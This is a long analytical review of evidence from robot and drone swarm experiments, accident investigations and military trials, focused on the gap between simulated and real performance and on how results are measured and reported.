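Quadcopters flying at the same altitude have to avoid each other, and delay determines how close they can fly. In *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots*, a position took about 0.4 ± 0.2 seconds to get from one drone's satellite receiver to another drone. Occasionally, a drone received no messages for a second or more. The drones also lagged about 1.5 seconds behind changes in commanded velocity. To compensate, each drone calculated the velocity it would need about a second later.

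The team considered 6 to 10 metres the closest safe spacing at speeds of up to 4 metres per second, with satellite positions accurate to about 2 metres. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. A drone flying at 4 metres per second covers 6 metres in 1.5 seconds, and if position errors place two drones each 2 metres too far from the other, they are 4 metres closer than they appear.

In one flight, nine drones followed a tenth round a 60 by 40 metre rectangle at 2 metres per second. The correlation between their headings averaged 0.84 and was lower at the corners. This is good evidence that the controller could handle its own delays in light wind, but the paper gives no simulated score for the same flight.

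The group's earlier controller did not work at higher speeds, and getting beyond ten drones took another four years of experiments and redesign, according to the project page for *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018). The new controller had eleven settings, which an evolutionary algorithm tuned in simulation. For each flocking speed, the algorithm tried 15,000 combinations, each in a simulated ten-minute flight of 100 drones. The score ran from 0 to 1 and combined speed, shared heading, cohesion and distance from walls and other drones.

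At 4 metres per second, the best combination scored 0.92. When the team simulated it another 100 times, it averaged only 0.81, and some drones came within 3 metres of each other, which the team counted as a collision. Part of this drop is unrelated to the reality gap. When an algorithm picks the highest of 15,000 noisy scores, that score is probably due partly to luck, so developers should retest the chosen combination even if they work only in simulation.

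Vásárhelyi and colleagues adjusted the settings that had scored best in simulation before flying real drones. The algorithm had favoured dense flocks because drones that are close together stay in contact and share a heading more easily, and the score penalised occasional near misses only slightly. The team strengthened repulsion and alignment and let the drones start turning earlier at the virtual walls, which made the flock sparser and slower to respond. They relied on their experience to make these changes, and warn that others would need a good deal of it to adapt the controller to different vehicles.

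Thirty drones then flew at 4, 6 and 8 metres per second for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, without a collision. The smallest distance between any two stayed between about 5 and 15 metres. The simulation had used a constant radio delay of one second, a deliberately pessimistic value. In the real flights, drones received on average 40 to 80% of the messages that nearby drones sent, but each drone sent about eleven a second, and reception within 20 metres was nearly perfect. Each drone also estimated where its neighbours had moved since their last message.

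The method as a whole, which optimises in a harsh simulation and then adds a margin, succeeded in these flights. The flights don't measure the reality gap, because the real drones used different settings from those that were optimal in simulation. Readers also can't calculate a success rate, because the team selected the three flights it presents in detail as examples of typical patterns and doesn't state how many it made in total.

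### A hundred drones and a broken safety distance

With larger swarms, the average result and the worst moment can tell different stories. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, flew 100 drones inside a circle with a radius of 125 metres. These drones did not flock. Each one had its own series of destinations on the edge of the circle and had to cross the paths of the others, in two layers 14 metres apart. (Light shows have used more than 5,000 drones, but those follow routes planned in advance and do not resolve conflicts in the air.)

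The team measured how fast the drones moved along the direct line to their destinations. The average was 3.57 metres per second in real flights and 3.52 in a simulation with the same settings, a performance gap of less than 2%.

The drones were also supposed to stay at least 3 metres apart. They came closer than that a few times in the 400 seconds the team analysed, but never closer than 1.5 metres, according to the flight logs. No drones collided, but the researchers advise anyone who repeats the experiment to allow for a larger reality gap and make the drones avoid each other from farther away.

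The team had deliberately chosen simulation settings that traded some safety for faster traffic, and simulated drones also occasionally broke the 3-metre limit. The near misses therefore do not prove that the simulator was wrong about safety. Settling the question would require the smallest distance from a simulation with the same settings as the flight, which the paper does not report.

The real minimum distance may also have been less than 1.5 metres, because the team recovered flight logs from only 97 of the 100 drones. The three missing logs hardly affect the average speed, but they leave out 294 of the 4,950 pairs of drones, and any of those pairs could have come closest.

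A test with 100 drones may also underestimate the risk of collisions in larger swarms. When Balázs and colleagues simulated 5,000 drones at the same density, average speed stayed almost the same, but the number of near misses rose about 270-fold for a 50-fold increase in drones, or more than fivefold per drone.

### Evolved controllers for boats

In the indoor e-puck experiments, neural networks produced by neuro-evolution did hardly better than a random walk on real robots. Neuro-evolution had given a more favourable result several years earlier with boats in Lisbon. Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, built ten boats, each 60 centimetres long and costing about 300 euros, and evolved neural networks to steer them. For each of four tasks, they ran the evolutionary search ten times and picked the three best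 networks. They then tested these networks on eight boats in a partly enclosed basin connected to the river Tagus.

| Task | In simulation | On the water |
|---|---|---|
| Homing: travel to a series of waypoints | Boats settled about 10 m from each waypoint | About the same |
| Dispersion: keep 20 m from the nearest boat | Average error of about 1 m | 2 m with the best network, considerably more with the other two |
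| Clustering: gather in one group | Varied with the starting positions | One network did better, one worse and one about the same |
| Monitoring: keep covering an area of 10,000 m² | Lower coverage | Significantly higher coverage |

Duarte and colleagues conclude that the controllers generally crossed the reality gap, which is a fair conclusion for homing. In dispersion, the real error was at least twice the simulated error, although 2 metres is still small compared with the 20-metre target. The three networks had scored about equally well in simulation, so those scores could not be used to predict which would do best on the water.

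The dispersion error arose because the real boats made wider circles than the simulated ones. The networks had learned to keep each boat in position by making it circle slowly, and the wider circles carried the real boats away from where they were meant to stay. The average drift of 0.2 metres per second, twice as fast as in the simulation, probably mattered less. It would move a boat 18 metres in a 90-second trial, but if it carries all the boats in the same direction, the distances between them stay the same.

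The better result in monitoring was also a sign that the simulator was wrong about the boats' speed. Some of the real boats were faster than the simulated ones and covered more water in the same time. The same error could be harmful in other tasks, such as one where the boats had to stop close to each other.

Several things may explain why these networks did better than those on the e-pucks. The boats' inputs were distances and directions calculated from satellite positions, which are easier to simulate than the readings of a small infrared sensor. The training penalised boats for coming within 3 metres of each other, so the networks had little opportunity to exploit unrealistic collisions. It also varied the number of boats, their speeds and the current. But the team did not test a random walk or any other simple program on the water, so it is unclear how well one would have performed.

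The trials are stronger evidence about how the swarm copes with faults. Motors often cut out for a while, which left a boat standing still or going round in circles, and satellite positions were often wrong. The speed difference between the fastest and slowest boats reached 0.6 metres per second, compared with 0.1 in simulation. The training had not included motor failures, yet the swarm as a whole kept working. The team also removed four of eight boats five minutes into a monitoring run, then added two after another five minutes. Coverage fell and rose roughly in proportion to the number of boats. Monitoring is an easy task to continue when boats fail, because a boat that stops leaves its share of the area uncovered but seldom disturbs the others.

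### Weather, repeat flights and outside equipment

The outdoor studies differ widely in how much they tested and how much help the robots had:

| Study | Largest group | Wind | Tests reported | Positioning | Use of a ground station |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauert and colleagues | 10 planes | Not reported | 3 flights, one per setting | Satellite | Monitoring; commands to start, stop and land |
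| *Outdoor flocking and formation flight* | 10 drones | Average below 11 km/h | Total not stated | Satellite, to about 2 m | Monitoring and changes of settings |
| Duarte and colleagues | 10 boats | 15 to 40 km/h | Usually 3 trials per network and task | Satellite and compass | Not needed for coordination |
| Vásárhelyi and colleagues | 30 drones | Up to about 40 km/h tolerated | 3 selected flights | Satellite, to 2 or 3 m | Not needed for control |
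| Balázs and colleagues | 100 drones | Not reported | 1 flight, 400 s analysed | Satellite with corrections | Sent the corrections |
| Verdoucq and colleagues | 10 drones, plus an intruder | 18 to 22 km/h, gusts of 33 | Each scenario at least twice | Satellite with corrections, to about 10 cm | Relayed positions and commands |

A wind limit is sensible, but it means the results apply only to days when the team was willing to fly. Two of the studies do not report the wind, so a reader can't tell whether their conditions were easier or harder than Verdoucq's. Balázs and colleagues also required stable satellite reception and programmed their drones to fly home or land if they detected a serious fault. These precautions are good practice, but they exclude some of the situations in which a swarm is most likely to fail.

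Verdoucq's drones provide the best measurement of the gap, but they were also among the most dependent on outside equipment. A fault at the control centre could have affected all ten at once, whereas Hauert's planes could keep flying and land safely with the ground station switched off. Verdoucq and colleagues also used corrected positions, which remove most of the satellite error, so the gap they measured does not include the larger errors of an ordinary receiver.

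In all six studies, the robots relied on satellite positioning and got their neighbours' positions by radio. Jamming or a blocked sky could therefore disable these swarms even if their controllers were perfect. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, avoid both dependencies. Each of their five drones uses a laser scanner to estimate its own position and to detect neighbours and obstacles. Only one drone knows the route, and the others learned in simulation to stay near whatever drones they could see, without knowing which one was leading. The team flew them indoors and outdoors without satellite positioning or communication between drones.

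This removes the radio delay but creates new sources of error, because a neighbour can disappear behind a tree or another drone, or leave the scanner's field of view. The team also deliberately left out an alignment rule, because matching the average heading of all neighbours would weaken the leader's influence. Verdoucq's measurements of the alignment gain therefore don't apply to this swarm, and its developers would need to run their own flights to look for its critical settings, if it has any.

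## Reports from exercises, accidents and deployments

Outside research sites, accidents can provide better evidence about large groups of drones than demonstrations, because investigators have to find out what went wrong. On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 drones (remotely piloted aircraft, or RPA) for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne and lost 427 of them in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) traces the loss to wind and explains how the crew came to launch in it.

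Despite the title, this was a scripted fleet, not a swarm. Each drone followed its own list of timed waypoints and had no sensors for avoiding the others. The drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart, so they were safe only if each was in the right place at the right time.

### A light show in too much wind

The crew had planned to test the show program with ten drones the night before the show, mainly to check for interference at the site. The wind was well above the manufacturer's limit of 8 metres per second, so they cut the test to a short hover at 10 metres. The hover succeeded, but it showed little about how 500 drones would cope at up to 126 metres.

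The crew last measured the wind 13 minutes before launch, when it was 7 metres per second at ground level. The pilot knew it was probably stronger higher up. The forecast for an airport about 11 kilometres away was for a steady wind of about 9 metres per second, with gusts of 14, but the crew expected conditions to ease.

The drones took off and stacked up in ten layers above the launch site. They began to move towards the show area 56 seconds after the launch command, by which time the control computer had already shown about a quarter of them out of position. Over the next 40 seconds or so, the wind reading climbed from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second. Drones in the upper layers dropped into the lower ones and collided. The pilot then ordered the whole fleet to hold position, but even at full power the motors could not both do that and keep the drones in the air. Most of them came down in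 the harbour. At the worst moment, 397 drones were more than 0.8 metres out of position.

The control software estimated the wind from each drone's tilt, motor speeds and distance off course, and displayed the highest estimate in the fleet. It gave no alarm when the wind passed the limit. Neither pilot knew that the display existed, or that the operator's wind plan allowed them to send up a single drone first to check conditions.

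The investigators examined human as well as technical factors. The harbour authority had allowed only 15 minutes for a 10-minute show, the client was waiting for a decision, and the operator's new chief executive had come to watch. The pilot had flown more than 30 shows without incident, and the company had never cancelled one because of wind. That record gave the crew confidence, but it did not show that the drones could fly safely in winds above the limit. The investigators also considered interference with satellite signals, faked signals and a hijacking of the fleet, and found no sign of any of them.

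### What a scripted fleet can show about swarms

The Melbourne drones did not respond to each other, so the accident provides no evidence about alignment gains or critical regions, but its physical causes would also affect a swarm. The swarm of boats in Lisbon kept working when some motors cut out, whereas the wind in Melbourne overpowered most of the fleet at once. Extra drones do not help when one cause disables all of them, and a test that removes a few robots at random will not reveal such a cause.

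Local collision avoidance might have prevented some of the collisions, but it could not have kept the fleet in the air, because a drone that already needs full power to hold its position has none left to avoid a neighbour. A simulation would show this only if it included the limits of the motors. The research flights didn't test wind this strong either. The highest wind reading in Melbourne, about 67 kilometres per hour, was twice the strongest gust in which Verdoucq's team flew.

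A test of one drone would also miss problems with emergency commands. "Return to launch" makes sense for a single drone in trouble, but the investigators note that giving the command to the whole fleet would probably have caused many collisions, because the drones could not detect each other. Developers therefore need to test emergency behaviour with the whole group, at least in simulation.

The control computer mostly reported faults drone by drone, in separate boxes on the screen, and the crew did not connect them with the wind. A measure for the whole group, such as the share of drones out of position, might have made the connection easier. A rule to stop once that share reached 10% would have required the crew to act while the fleet was still above the launch site. Landing 500 stacked drones in that wind would also have been risky, but the fleet would not have flown on into much stronger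 wind.

The safety distance for spectators depended on the same assumption about wind. For a show at the maximum permitted height of 120 metres, the operator's rules required at least 70 metres between the edge of the flying area and the public. The actual distance to a public jetty was roughly 50 metres. The investigators calculated that the fleet would have needed more than 100 metres at twice the wind limit. The wind therefore both made a loss of control more likely and made the planned safety distance inadequate.

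A test flight with one drone would probably have prevented the accident. The investigators consider it highly likely that a single drone sent up to show height would have met the same conditions as the fleet. The operator has since introduced such test flights and added several points in the launch sequence at which the crew must decide whether to continue.

A second accident may add to this evidence. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2026) is investigating the loss of 89 drones at a show at Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026, in which nobody was hurt. Its notice classes the accident partly under "datalink", which may point to a communication problem but is not a finding about the cause. The notice does not give the size of the fleet, so the share lost cannot be worked out from it. The investigators expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

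### Drone boats that stopped

Public evidence about military accidents is usually more limited. In August 2025, David Jeans of Reuters reported that an autonomous boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before. While officials were trying to fix the software, another boat hit it, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats. In a test weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

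The Navy hopes eventually to have boats that move in swarms without human command. The accounts of these tests do not establish that the boats were coordinating, so they are evidence about autonomous boats operating near each other but not clearly about swarms.

The explanation of both accidents comes from one person, who spoke to Jeans anonymously and blamed a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment. Video of the collision shows the moving boat hitting a wave and rising out of the water just before the impact, according to The Maritime Executive (2025). The wave may have made the collision worse. The video cannot show whether the moving boat had detected the one in its path, though the moving boat's sensor logs might.

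A similar fault had affected a larger group in May 2025. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on a Navy attempt to launch 30 drone boats that ran on Lattice, software from the American defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their commands and automatically idled. Crews were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software.

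Anduril confirms part of this. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky reports that, according to the company, "several" boats had to be towed in because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed. "Several" may or may not mean all 30. If three boats in a group of 30 stop, the others may still be able to do the job, but a fault that stops all 30 is another case of a single cause defeating the whole group.

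Stopping after a software fault is reasonable for a boat alone in open water, but in a group the stopped boat becomes an obstacle, as the collision in July showed.

### Exercises described as swarms

In January 2026, US officials announced the first armed drone swarm on American soil. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) describes how a single operator controlled four drones at Camp Blanding in Florida, with one "leader" drone guiding the other three to inflatable targets. A defence official said the drones shared a communication system and struck almost simultaneously. The official did not specify whether or how the demonstration used AI when asked.

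A swarm can have a single operator, and the flights of Choi and colleagues showed that it can also have a leader. The group in Florida was a small swarm if each of the three followers chose where to go by responding to its neighbours, but it was a remotely directed group if the leader or the operator sent each follower a target. The official's description and the video are consistent with either possibility.

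The US Army held a live-fire test at Grafenwoehr in Germany on 12 November 2026. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026), drones launched from a robotic vehicle struck a target autonomously, and soldiers flew another drone by hand in a separate strike. The article doesn't give the number of drones, the wind speed, the number of attempts or the hit rate. It doesn't call the drones a swarm either; that word comes from the headline of Singsit's *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (2026). "Autonomously" describes how much a person had to do, and several drones can each attack autonomously without coordinating.

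Two European projects have "swarm" in their names, but the names are not evidence that either system is a swarm in the sense used here. In June 2026, the Italian company Leonardo and the Turkish drone maker Baykar completed a first phase of live flights for K-SWARM. Singsit (2026), in *Leonardo and Baykar complete first K-SWARM live flight tests in Türkiye*, describes it as a programme to improve coordination between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let drones work together under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. Neither aim requires local coordination, because a central computer could achieve both by giving every aircraft its route.

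Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, report that four US Air Force drones, two each of two types, flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida at the start of December for Exercise Emerald Flag. The drones are there to work with crewed fighters, so they are part of a mixed team and not a swarm. The exercise may still provide relevant evidence about radio links and how people direct several aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who directs operations for the unit preparing the drones for service, said beforehand that the trial would be small, and that building trust would be as valuable as learning whether the radio works. Trevithick and Altman wrote just after the drones arrived, so they had no results to report.

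Reports of combat use can be even harder to assess. DefenseScoop mentions that Israel reportedly used the first known drone swarm in Gaza in 2021, but gives no figures for its size or performance, so readers cannot use the report to estimate how reliable the system was.

### Successes and failures without a total

A demonstration can prove that something is possible, but to estimate how often it works, a reader also needs to know how many attempts the team made. If a group of drones completes its task in one attempt out of three on average, a team that makes five attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success, and it can publish the video of that one. The accounts of Camp Blanding and Grafenwoehr do not mention earlier attempts. There may have been none, but a reader can't tell whether the systems were reliable or the teams were lucky.

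Reports of failure are selective too, because the press covers a boat leaping over another boat but not fifty uneventful runs. After a series of critical articles in late 2025, Anduril argued that journalists had picked out a handful of setbacks and ignored the context. Most of the incidents involved single drones rather than swarms, but the dispute is useful because both sides discussed how many tests there had been.

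In *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, Anduril told Reuters that the reported cases were isolated examples across hundreds of tests. In the reply that Chomsky describes, the company cited thousands of tests a year by more than 200 engineers at six sites, and admitted that "we do fail … a lot". The two totals may cover different products or periods. Neither includes a count of failures, and Reuters could not determine how many test flights of Altius, one of the company's drones, had failed.

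Anduril is right that failures should be judged against the number of tests, since two crashes in ten flights is a worse record than two in a thousand. But its admission also implies that the press reported only some of the failures. Dividing the reported failures by the rough public total of tests would therefore give a failure rate that is too low.

Even a complete list of failures would depend on what the company counts as a failure. It could record one Altius trial, for example, as a failure, a postponement or a success. Routine checks at another site revealed a problem with the launch tube's recoil, so the team paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew successfully two days later.

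Companies often publish flying time rather than outcomes. Anduril's spokesperson said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but did not say how those flights turned out. The total shows that Altius has been used a good deal, but not how often it crashed. Hours flown in calm conditions near a base are also weak evidence of how it would fly in strong wind or under jamming.

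Performance figures can be just as hard to interpret. Anduril said that an Army unit with its Ghost X drone "performed 300 percent more effectively" against an opposing force than units without it. Chomsky's article does not define the figure, which could refer to targets found, time saved or an umpire's score. It also does not specify whether the units were otherwise similar. The same unit flew nearly 400 sorties in more than 200 hours, enough to calculate a useful failure rate if the Army or Anduril published the outcomes.

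### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to withhold some results, since an opponent could use detailed failure rates to learn which conditions a system cannot handle. Ukraine's armed forces cited laws on state secrets when they declined to discuss the performance of Anduril's equipment with Reuters. The US Air Force withheld details of the flight to Emerald Flag for operational security, although enthusiasts could still count the drones on public flight trackers. Companies also have commercial reasons not to publish faults that a competitor could quote, but these deserve less weight when the safety of bystanders is at stake.

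A lack of published failures is therefore weak evidence either that a system is reliable or that someone is hiding a bad record.

Organisations can also be selective about what they release. Anduril has acknowledged that early in the war in Ukraine, electronic warfare left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15%. It says it then redesigned Ghost and that the new version met higher standards in Ukraine and in US government tests. Chomsky's account of Anduril's reply includes no later hit rate for comparison. The early figure shows how much electronic warfare can affect performance, but none of the outdoor research flights included deliberate jamming.

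Secrecy is a weaker reason for leaving out basic facts about a public demonstration. At Camp Blanding, officials had already released a video of the drones and disclosed how many there were and how they were controlled. If they had also published the number of attempts, the wind speed and the reasons for any aborted runs, an opponent would probably have learned little more, but other readers would have learned whether the successful flight was typical.

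## Surveys of the measures and testbeds in use

Researchers usually publish more figures than armed forces and drone companies do, but readers can seldom compare figures across swarm papers. This problem is long-standing. Brambilla, Ferrante and colleagues (2013), in *Swarm robotics*, described swarm engineering as an emerging discipline that aimed at systematic procedures for designing and verifying swarms. Twelve years later, Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025), in *Towards applied swarm robotics*, still called it particularly important to develop standard measures and ways of evaluating swarms.

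### What reviewers found

Joshi, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms*, classified 36 works on mixed swarms, whose vehicles differ in role, build or where they operate. They found no standard measures of performance. Some works report mission time, the probability of detecting a target or the area covered. Others describe their results in words or use a success criterion that fits only their own scenario.

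Joshi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that mixed swarms are more resilient than uniform ones. Individual studies may support this for the missions they tested, but without a common measure nobody can tell how large the benefit is or whether it justifies the extra complexity.

Even with a clear measure, a test needs a fair comparison, as their own demonstration shows. They simulated a swarm of equally fast drones and one in which at least 30% of the drones were faster, and the mixed swarm covered the map sooner. But it also had a higher average speed, so the result doesn't show that variety itself helped. They could have tested this by comparing the mixed swarm with a uniform swarm of the same average speed.

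According to Kegeleirs and Birattari, researchers often assume that a swarm will tolerate faults, adapt to new conditions and work at any size, because these properties are part of the usual definition. The evidence is often a qualitative demonstration, such as a swarm that keeps working after a few robots fail.

The tasks can also be simpler than the real tasks they are named after. Foraging is one of the two most common missions in swarm robotics, but the robots typically carry nothing. In the e-puck experiments, the food was a black patch on the floor. Such a foraging score leaves out every failure to grip, lift or hold an object, so a warehouse could not use it to predict deliveries. Laboratory swarms are also usually dense, whereas many proposed uses would spread the robots thinly.

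Kegeleirs and Birattari blame much of this on the available robots. The cost of real experiments rises with swarm size, so laboratories buy small, cheap robots with noisy sensors and simplify the mission until those robots can do it. The alternatives are to build custom robots, which other teams can rarely reproduce, or to use only simulation. As of mid-2025, Kegeleirs and Birattari knew of no commercial or industrial deployment of a robot swarm.

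Phadke, Medrano and colleagues (2024), in *An analysis of trends in UAV swarm implementations in current research*, describe a growing emphasis on simulation over hardware in drone swarm research. That trend is consistent with the relative costs of the two, but it does not show what share of papers include real flights. Joshi and colleagues' table of 36 works does not show this either, because it sorts the works by type of mixture and does not record which ones involved real vehicles.

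Anyone counting simulated and real-world tests would need a rule for borderline cases. In *Flying by Inference*, for example, Arshid, Krayani and colleagues (2026) tested a route planner for drone swarms in simulation and then on recorded data from real flights. The recordings contain real noise, which makes this a harder test than simulation alone, but it is not a flight test because the recorded drones cannot react to the planner's decisions.

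### Five studies from 2026

The five recent studies compared below have little in common. Three are the indoor studies by Imran, Jin, Kraus and their co-authors, and the fourth is Choi's work on drones that use a laser scanner to follow a leader. In the fifth, *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026), language models directed ten simulated drones. A single model gave orders to all ten, so the group was not a swarm in the strict sense.

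| Study | Task | Robots | Simulated or real | Weather | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Follow a leader past obstacles | 5 drones | 100 simulated trials per setting; 1 real flight at each of 5 sites | Some wind outdoors, speed not given | Six in simulation, four of them in flight |
| Iannoli and colleagues | Cover an area, form a star, collect sensor readings | 10 drones | Simulated, 10 runs per model and mission | Clear and stable | Success, time, battery use, collisions, text processed by the model |
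| Imran and colleagues | Perform group movements on stage | 4 to 6, of three types | Real, 3 recordings per shared behaviour and robot type | Indoors | Polarisation, rotation, radial index |
| Jin and colleagues | Forage, pass a corridor, search and rescue | Up to 48 simulated, 8 real | Both | Indoors | Scores in simulation, videos of the real robots |
| Kraus and Kuckling | Several short missions, such as gathering | 3 real wheeled robots | 5 simulated runs and 1 real run per controller | Indoors | A score for each mission |

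No two of these studies share a task, and only Choi's team flew outdoors, so comparisons within a study are more useful than comparisons between studies. Choi and colleagues tested their controller against three others, running each 100 times in the same simulated forest with the same simulated laser scanner. Their controller succeeded in 72% of trials, and the others in 31%, 22% and 5%. These figures are comparable because only the controller changed, although Choi's team tuned the other three itself and reports no real flights with them.

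The team used six measures in simulation:

- success rate, the share of trials in which every drone followed the leader to the destination without a collision
- mission progress, the share of the distance to the destination that the leader covered
- flock radius, the distance from the centre of the flock to the farthest drone
- minimum separation, the distance between the two closest drones
- alignment, how closely each drone's direction matched the average direction of the flock
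- minimum distance to obstacles

The team made only one real flight per site, too few for a meaningful success rate, and reports only the last four measures for these flights. Alignment was 0.88 to 0.94 in simulation but 0.48 to 0.81 in reality. The team attributes the low values indoors to constant manoeuvring in tight spaces. The real flocks were also wider. The tightest had a radius of 2.30 metres, over 40% more than the loosest simulated flock. This consistent difference suggests a reality gap, but the simulated sites were not copies of the real ones, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the site.

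Some results in the study by Iannoli and colleagues are hard to interpret because the criterion for success differed between runs. The drones had to cover a 400 by 300 metre rectangle, with or without a planning tool that calculated where each drone should go. With the tool, a run succeeded only if all the drones reached their places and landed safely without a collision. Without the tool, a run succeeded if at least one drone took off and landed inside the rectangle and no drones collided.

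GPT 5.2 passed 20% of its runs with the tool and 100% without it, but the test without the tool was much easier, so this doesn't show that the tool did harm. Without the tool, Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 70% to 0% and GLM 4.7 from 100% to 70%. Because they did worse on an easier test, the tool had probably helped them. All six models in the study date from 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

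### Measures that share a name

Two papers can use "coverage" for different quantities. Iannoli and colleagues add up the areas that the drones' cameras can see and divide the total by the area of the rectangle. Ground that two drones can see counts twice, so a swarm can reach 100% coverage and still leave gaps. Their planning tool divides the rectangle into cells and sends one drone to each, high enough for its circular view to reach the cell's corners. If the cells are square, the circles add up to π/2 times the area of the rectangle, a coverage of 157%. Joshi and colleagues count each piece of ground once, so their coverage can never exceed 100%.

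Studies also define "collision" differently. Choi's team counts two drones as having collided when their centres are less than 0.4 metres apart, while Vásárhelyi's team used a limit of 3 metres in its simulations. The closest pair of Choi's drones was usually about 1.5 metres apart, so by Vásárhelyi's definition at least two of them would have been in collision for most of the flight.

Choi's "minimum separation" is the distance between the closest pair of drones at each moment, averaged over the flight. This average can hide a collision. If the closest pair is 1.5 metres apart for 99 seconds and 0.3 metres apart for one second, the average is 1.49 metres, even though two drones have collided. Balázs and colleagues instead reported the closest approach in their flight logs. Choi's team also plots the distance over time, which is better evidence of safety than the average, and reports that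 it always stayed above the collision limit.

Alignment scores can sometimes be converted from one measure to another. If all the drones fly at the same speed, Choi's formula gives the same value as polarisation. For five such drones, a score of 0.8 on either measure corresponds to 0.55 on the pairwise heading correlation that Virágh's team used.

### Shared testbeds

If every laboratory uses its own robots, a better score may come from the robots rather than the controller. Testing on a shared set of robots, space and measuring equipment, called a testbed, removes this uncertainty. The Georgia Institute of Technology runs the Robotarium, a testbed where researchers elsewhere can remotely test their programs on real robots.

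Kegeleirs and Birattari consider this a partial solution. Remote users cannot physically handle the robots or rearrange their surroundings, take longer to find errors, and may have to wait for access. The robots are more modern than e-pucks but still have limited abilities, and the facility cannot easily accommodate complex missions. It is therefore better suited to comparing controllers on simple tasks than to testing how a swarm copes with changing surroundings.

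Researchers in Bristol built the DOTS testbed for industrial tasks such as moving goods. It is closer to a possible commercial use, but it is also an indoor facility with its own type of robot.

Crazyswarm is a system for flying groups of Crazyflies, drones small enough to fit in a hand. It relies on motion capture and a ground station. Choi and colleagues credit this equipment with very precise indoor flight, but note that the whole group fails if the equipment does. Crazyswarm therefore suits studies of how drones move around each other when they know their positions, but not tests of whether they could locate each other without help.

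ARGoS is a simulator designed for swarms. Kegeleirs and Birattari note that it has less extensive documentation and a smaller user community than Gazebo, a general robot simulator, but that Gazebo often struggles with more than a few dozen robots. A team's choice of simulator can therefore limit the size of the swarm it tests. ARGoS also offers several physics engines, so two teams that use it may still simulate physics differently.

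### Repeating a simulation exactly

Repeating an experiment can be difficult even on one simulator. When robots learn their behaviour in ARGoS, the result depends on scenario files, training programs, settings, random seeds and software versions, which researchers usually coordinate by hand. *MARGoS* (Backert, Soorati and Ghofrani, 2026) presents a platform that manages these together. It records the settings so that later changes can be detected, and packages the whole experiment so that another user can run it.

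The team ran one training experiment and repeated it 20 times on the same hardware. All 20 repeats gave exactly the same final reward and area under the learning curve. The team also passed the experiment to a second, specially prepared user account ten times with MARGoS and ten times by hand. MARGoS cut the average handover time from 108 seconds to 37, but all 20 handovers worked, so the test gave no evidence that MARGoS made sharing more reliable. One developer carried out the evaluation, which did not include a transfer to another laboratory.

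Repeating a simulation exactly does not show that it matches reality. A computer generates its random numbers from a seed, so the same seed produces the same sensor errors at the same moments. If the simulated walls have no friction, they will have none in any repeat. A neural network from the e-puck experiments could get the same high score 20 times in simulation and still fail on the robots.

Twenty identical runs give no more information about a swarm's performance than one. Backert's repeats had a standard deviation of zero because nothing changed between them, and a different seed might have given a much better or worse result.

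Repeating a simulation exactly still helps find mistakes. If another team cannot reproduce a simulated score, it can check whether a forgotten setting is the cause before spending money on robots.

### Common tasks for robot arms

Researchers who work with robot arms have made more progress on shared tests in the real world. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) compared a wheeled robot, Stretch 3, with a four-legged one, Spot, in laboratories in two countries. Each robot had to open doors and drawers in an IKEA KALLAX shelf by at least 10 centimetres. A program generated random layouts of doors, drawers and empty spaces, each with a seed that another laboratory could use to rebuild it. A test could therefore be new to the robots and still repeatable.

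Spot did better than Stretch on both tasks across 568 trials, with average success rates for drawers of 88% and 64%. But small samples could reverse the order, since Spot's success rate was only 65% on one small set of layouts and Stretch's was 71% on another. The same researcher rebuilt the shared layouts in both laboratories, so the study doesn't show how much results would vary if separate teams rebuilt them.

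Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, worked on a much larger scale. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, they tested eight AI models on three types of robot with arms and on a humanoid. They hired up to 30 full-time operators. In one part, five models learned 20 set tasks from the same demonstrations and had 25 trials at each. In the other, operators at 124 sites made up tasks using the objects around them. Conditions differed widely between sites, but for each comparison the operators ran two models one after the other on the same robot, with the same objects and starting position, without knowing which model was which. This produced 5,699 comparisons.

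The best model depended on the robot. Across robot types, the rankings on the set tasks had an agreement of only 0.24, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Each type had its own five tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a swarm benchmark built around one standard robot might not show which controller is best on others. The earlier swap of controllers between e-pucks and Mercators points to the same risk.

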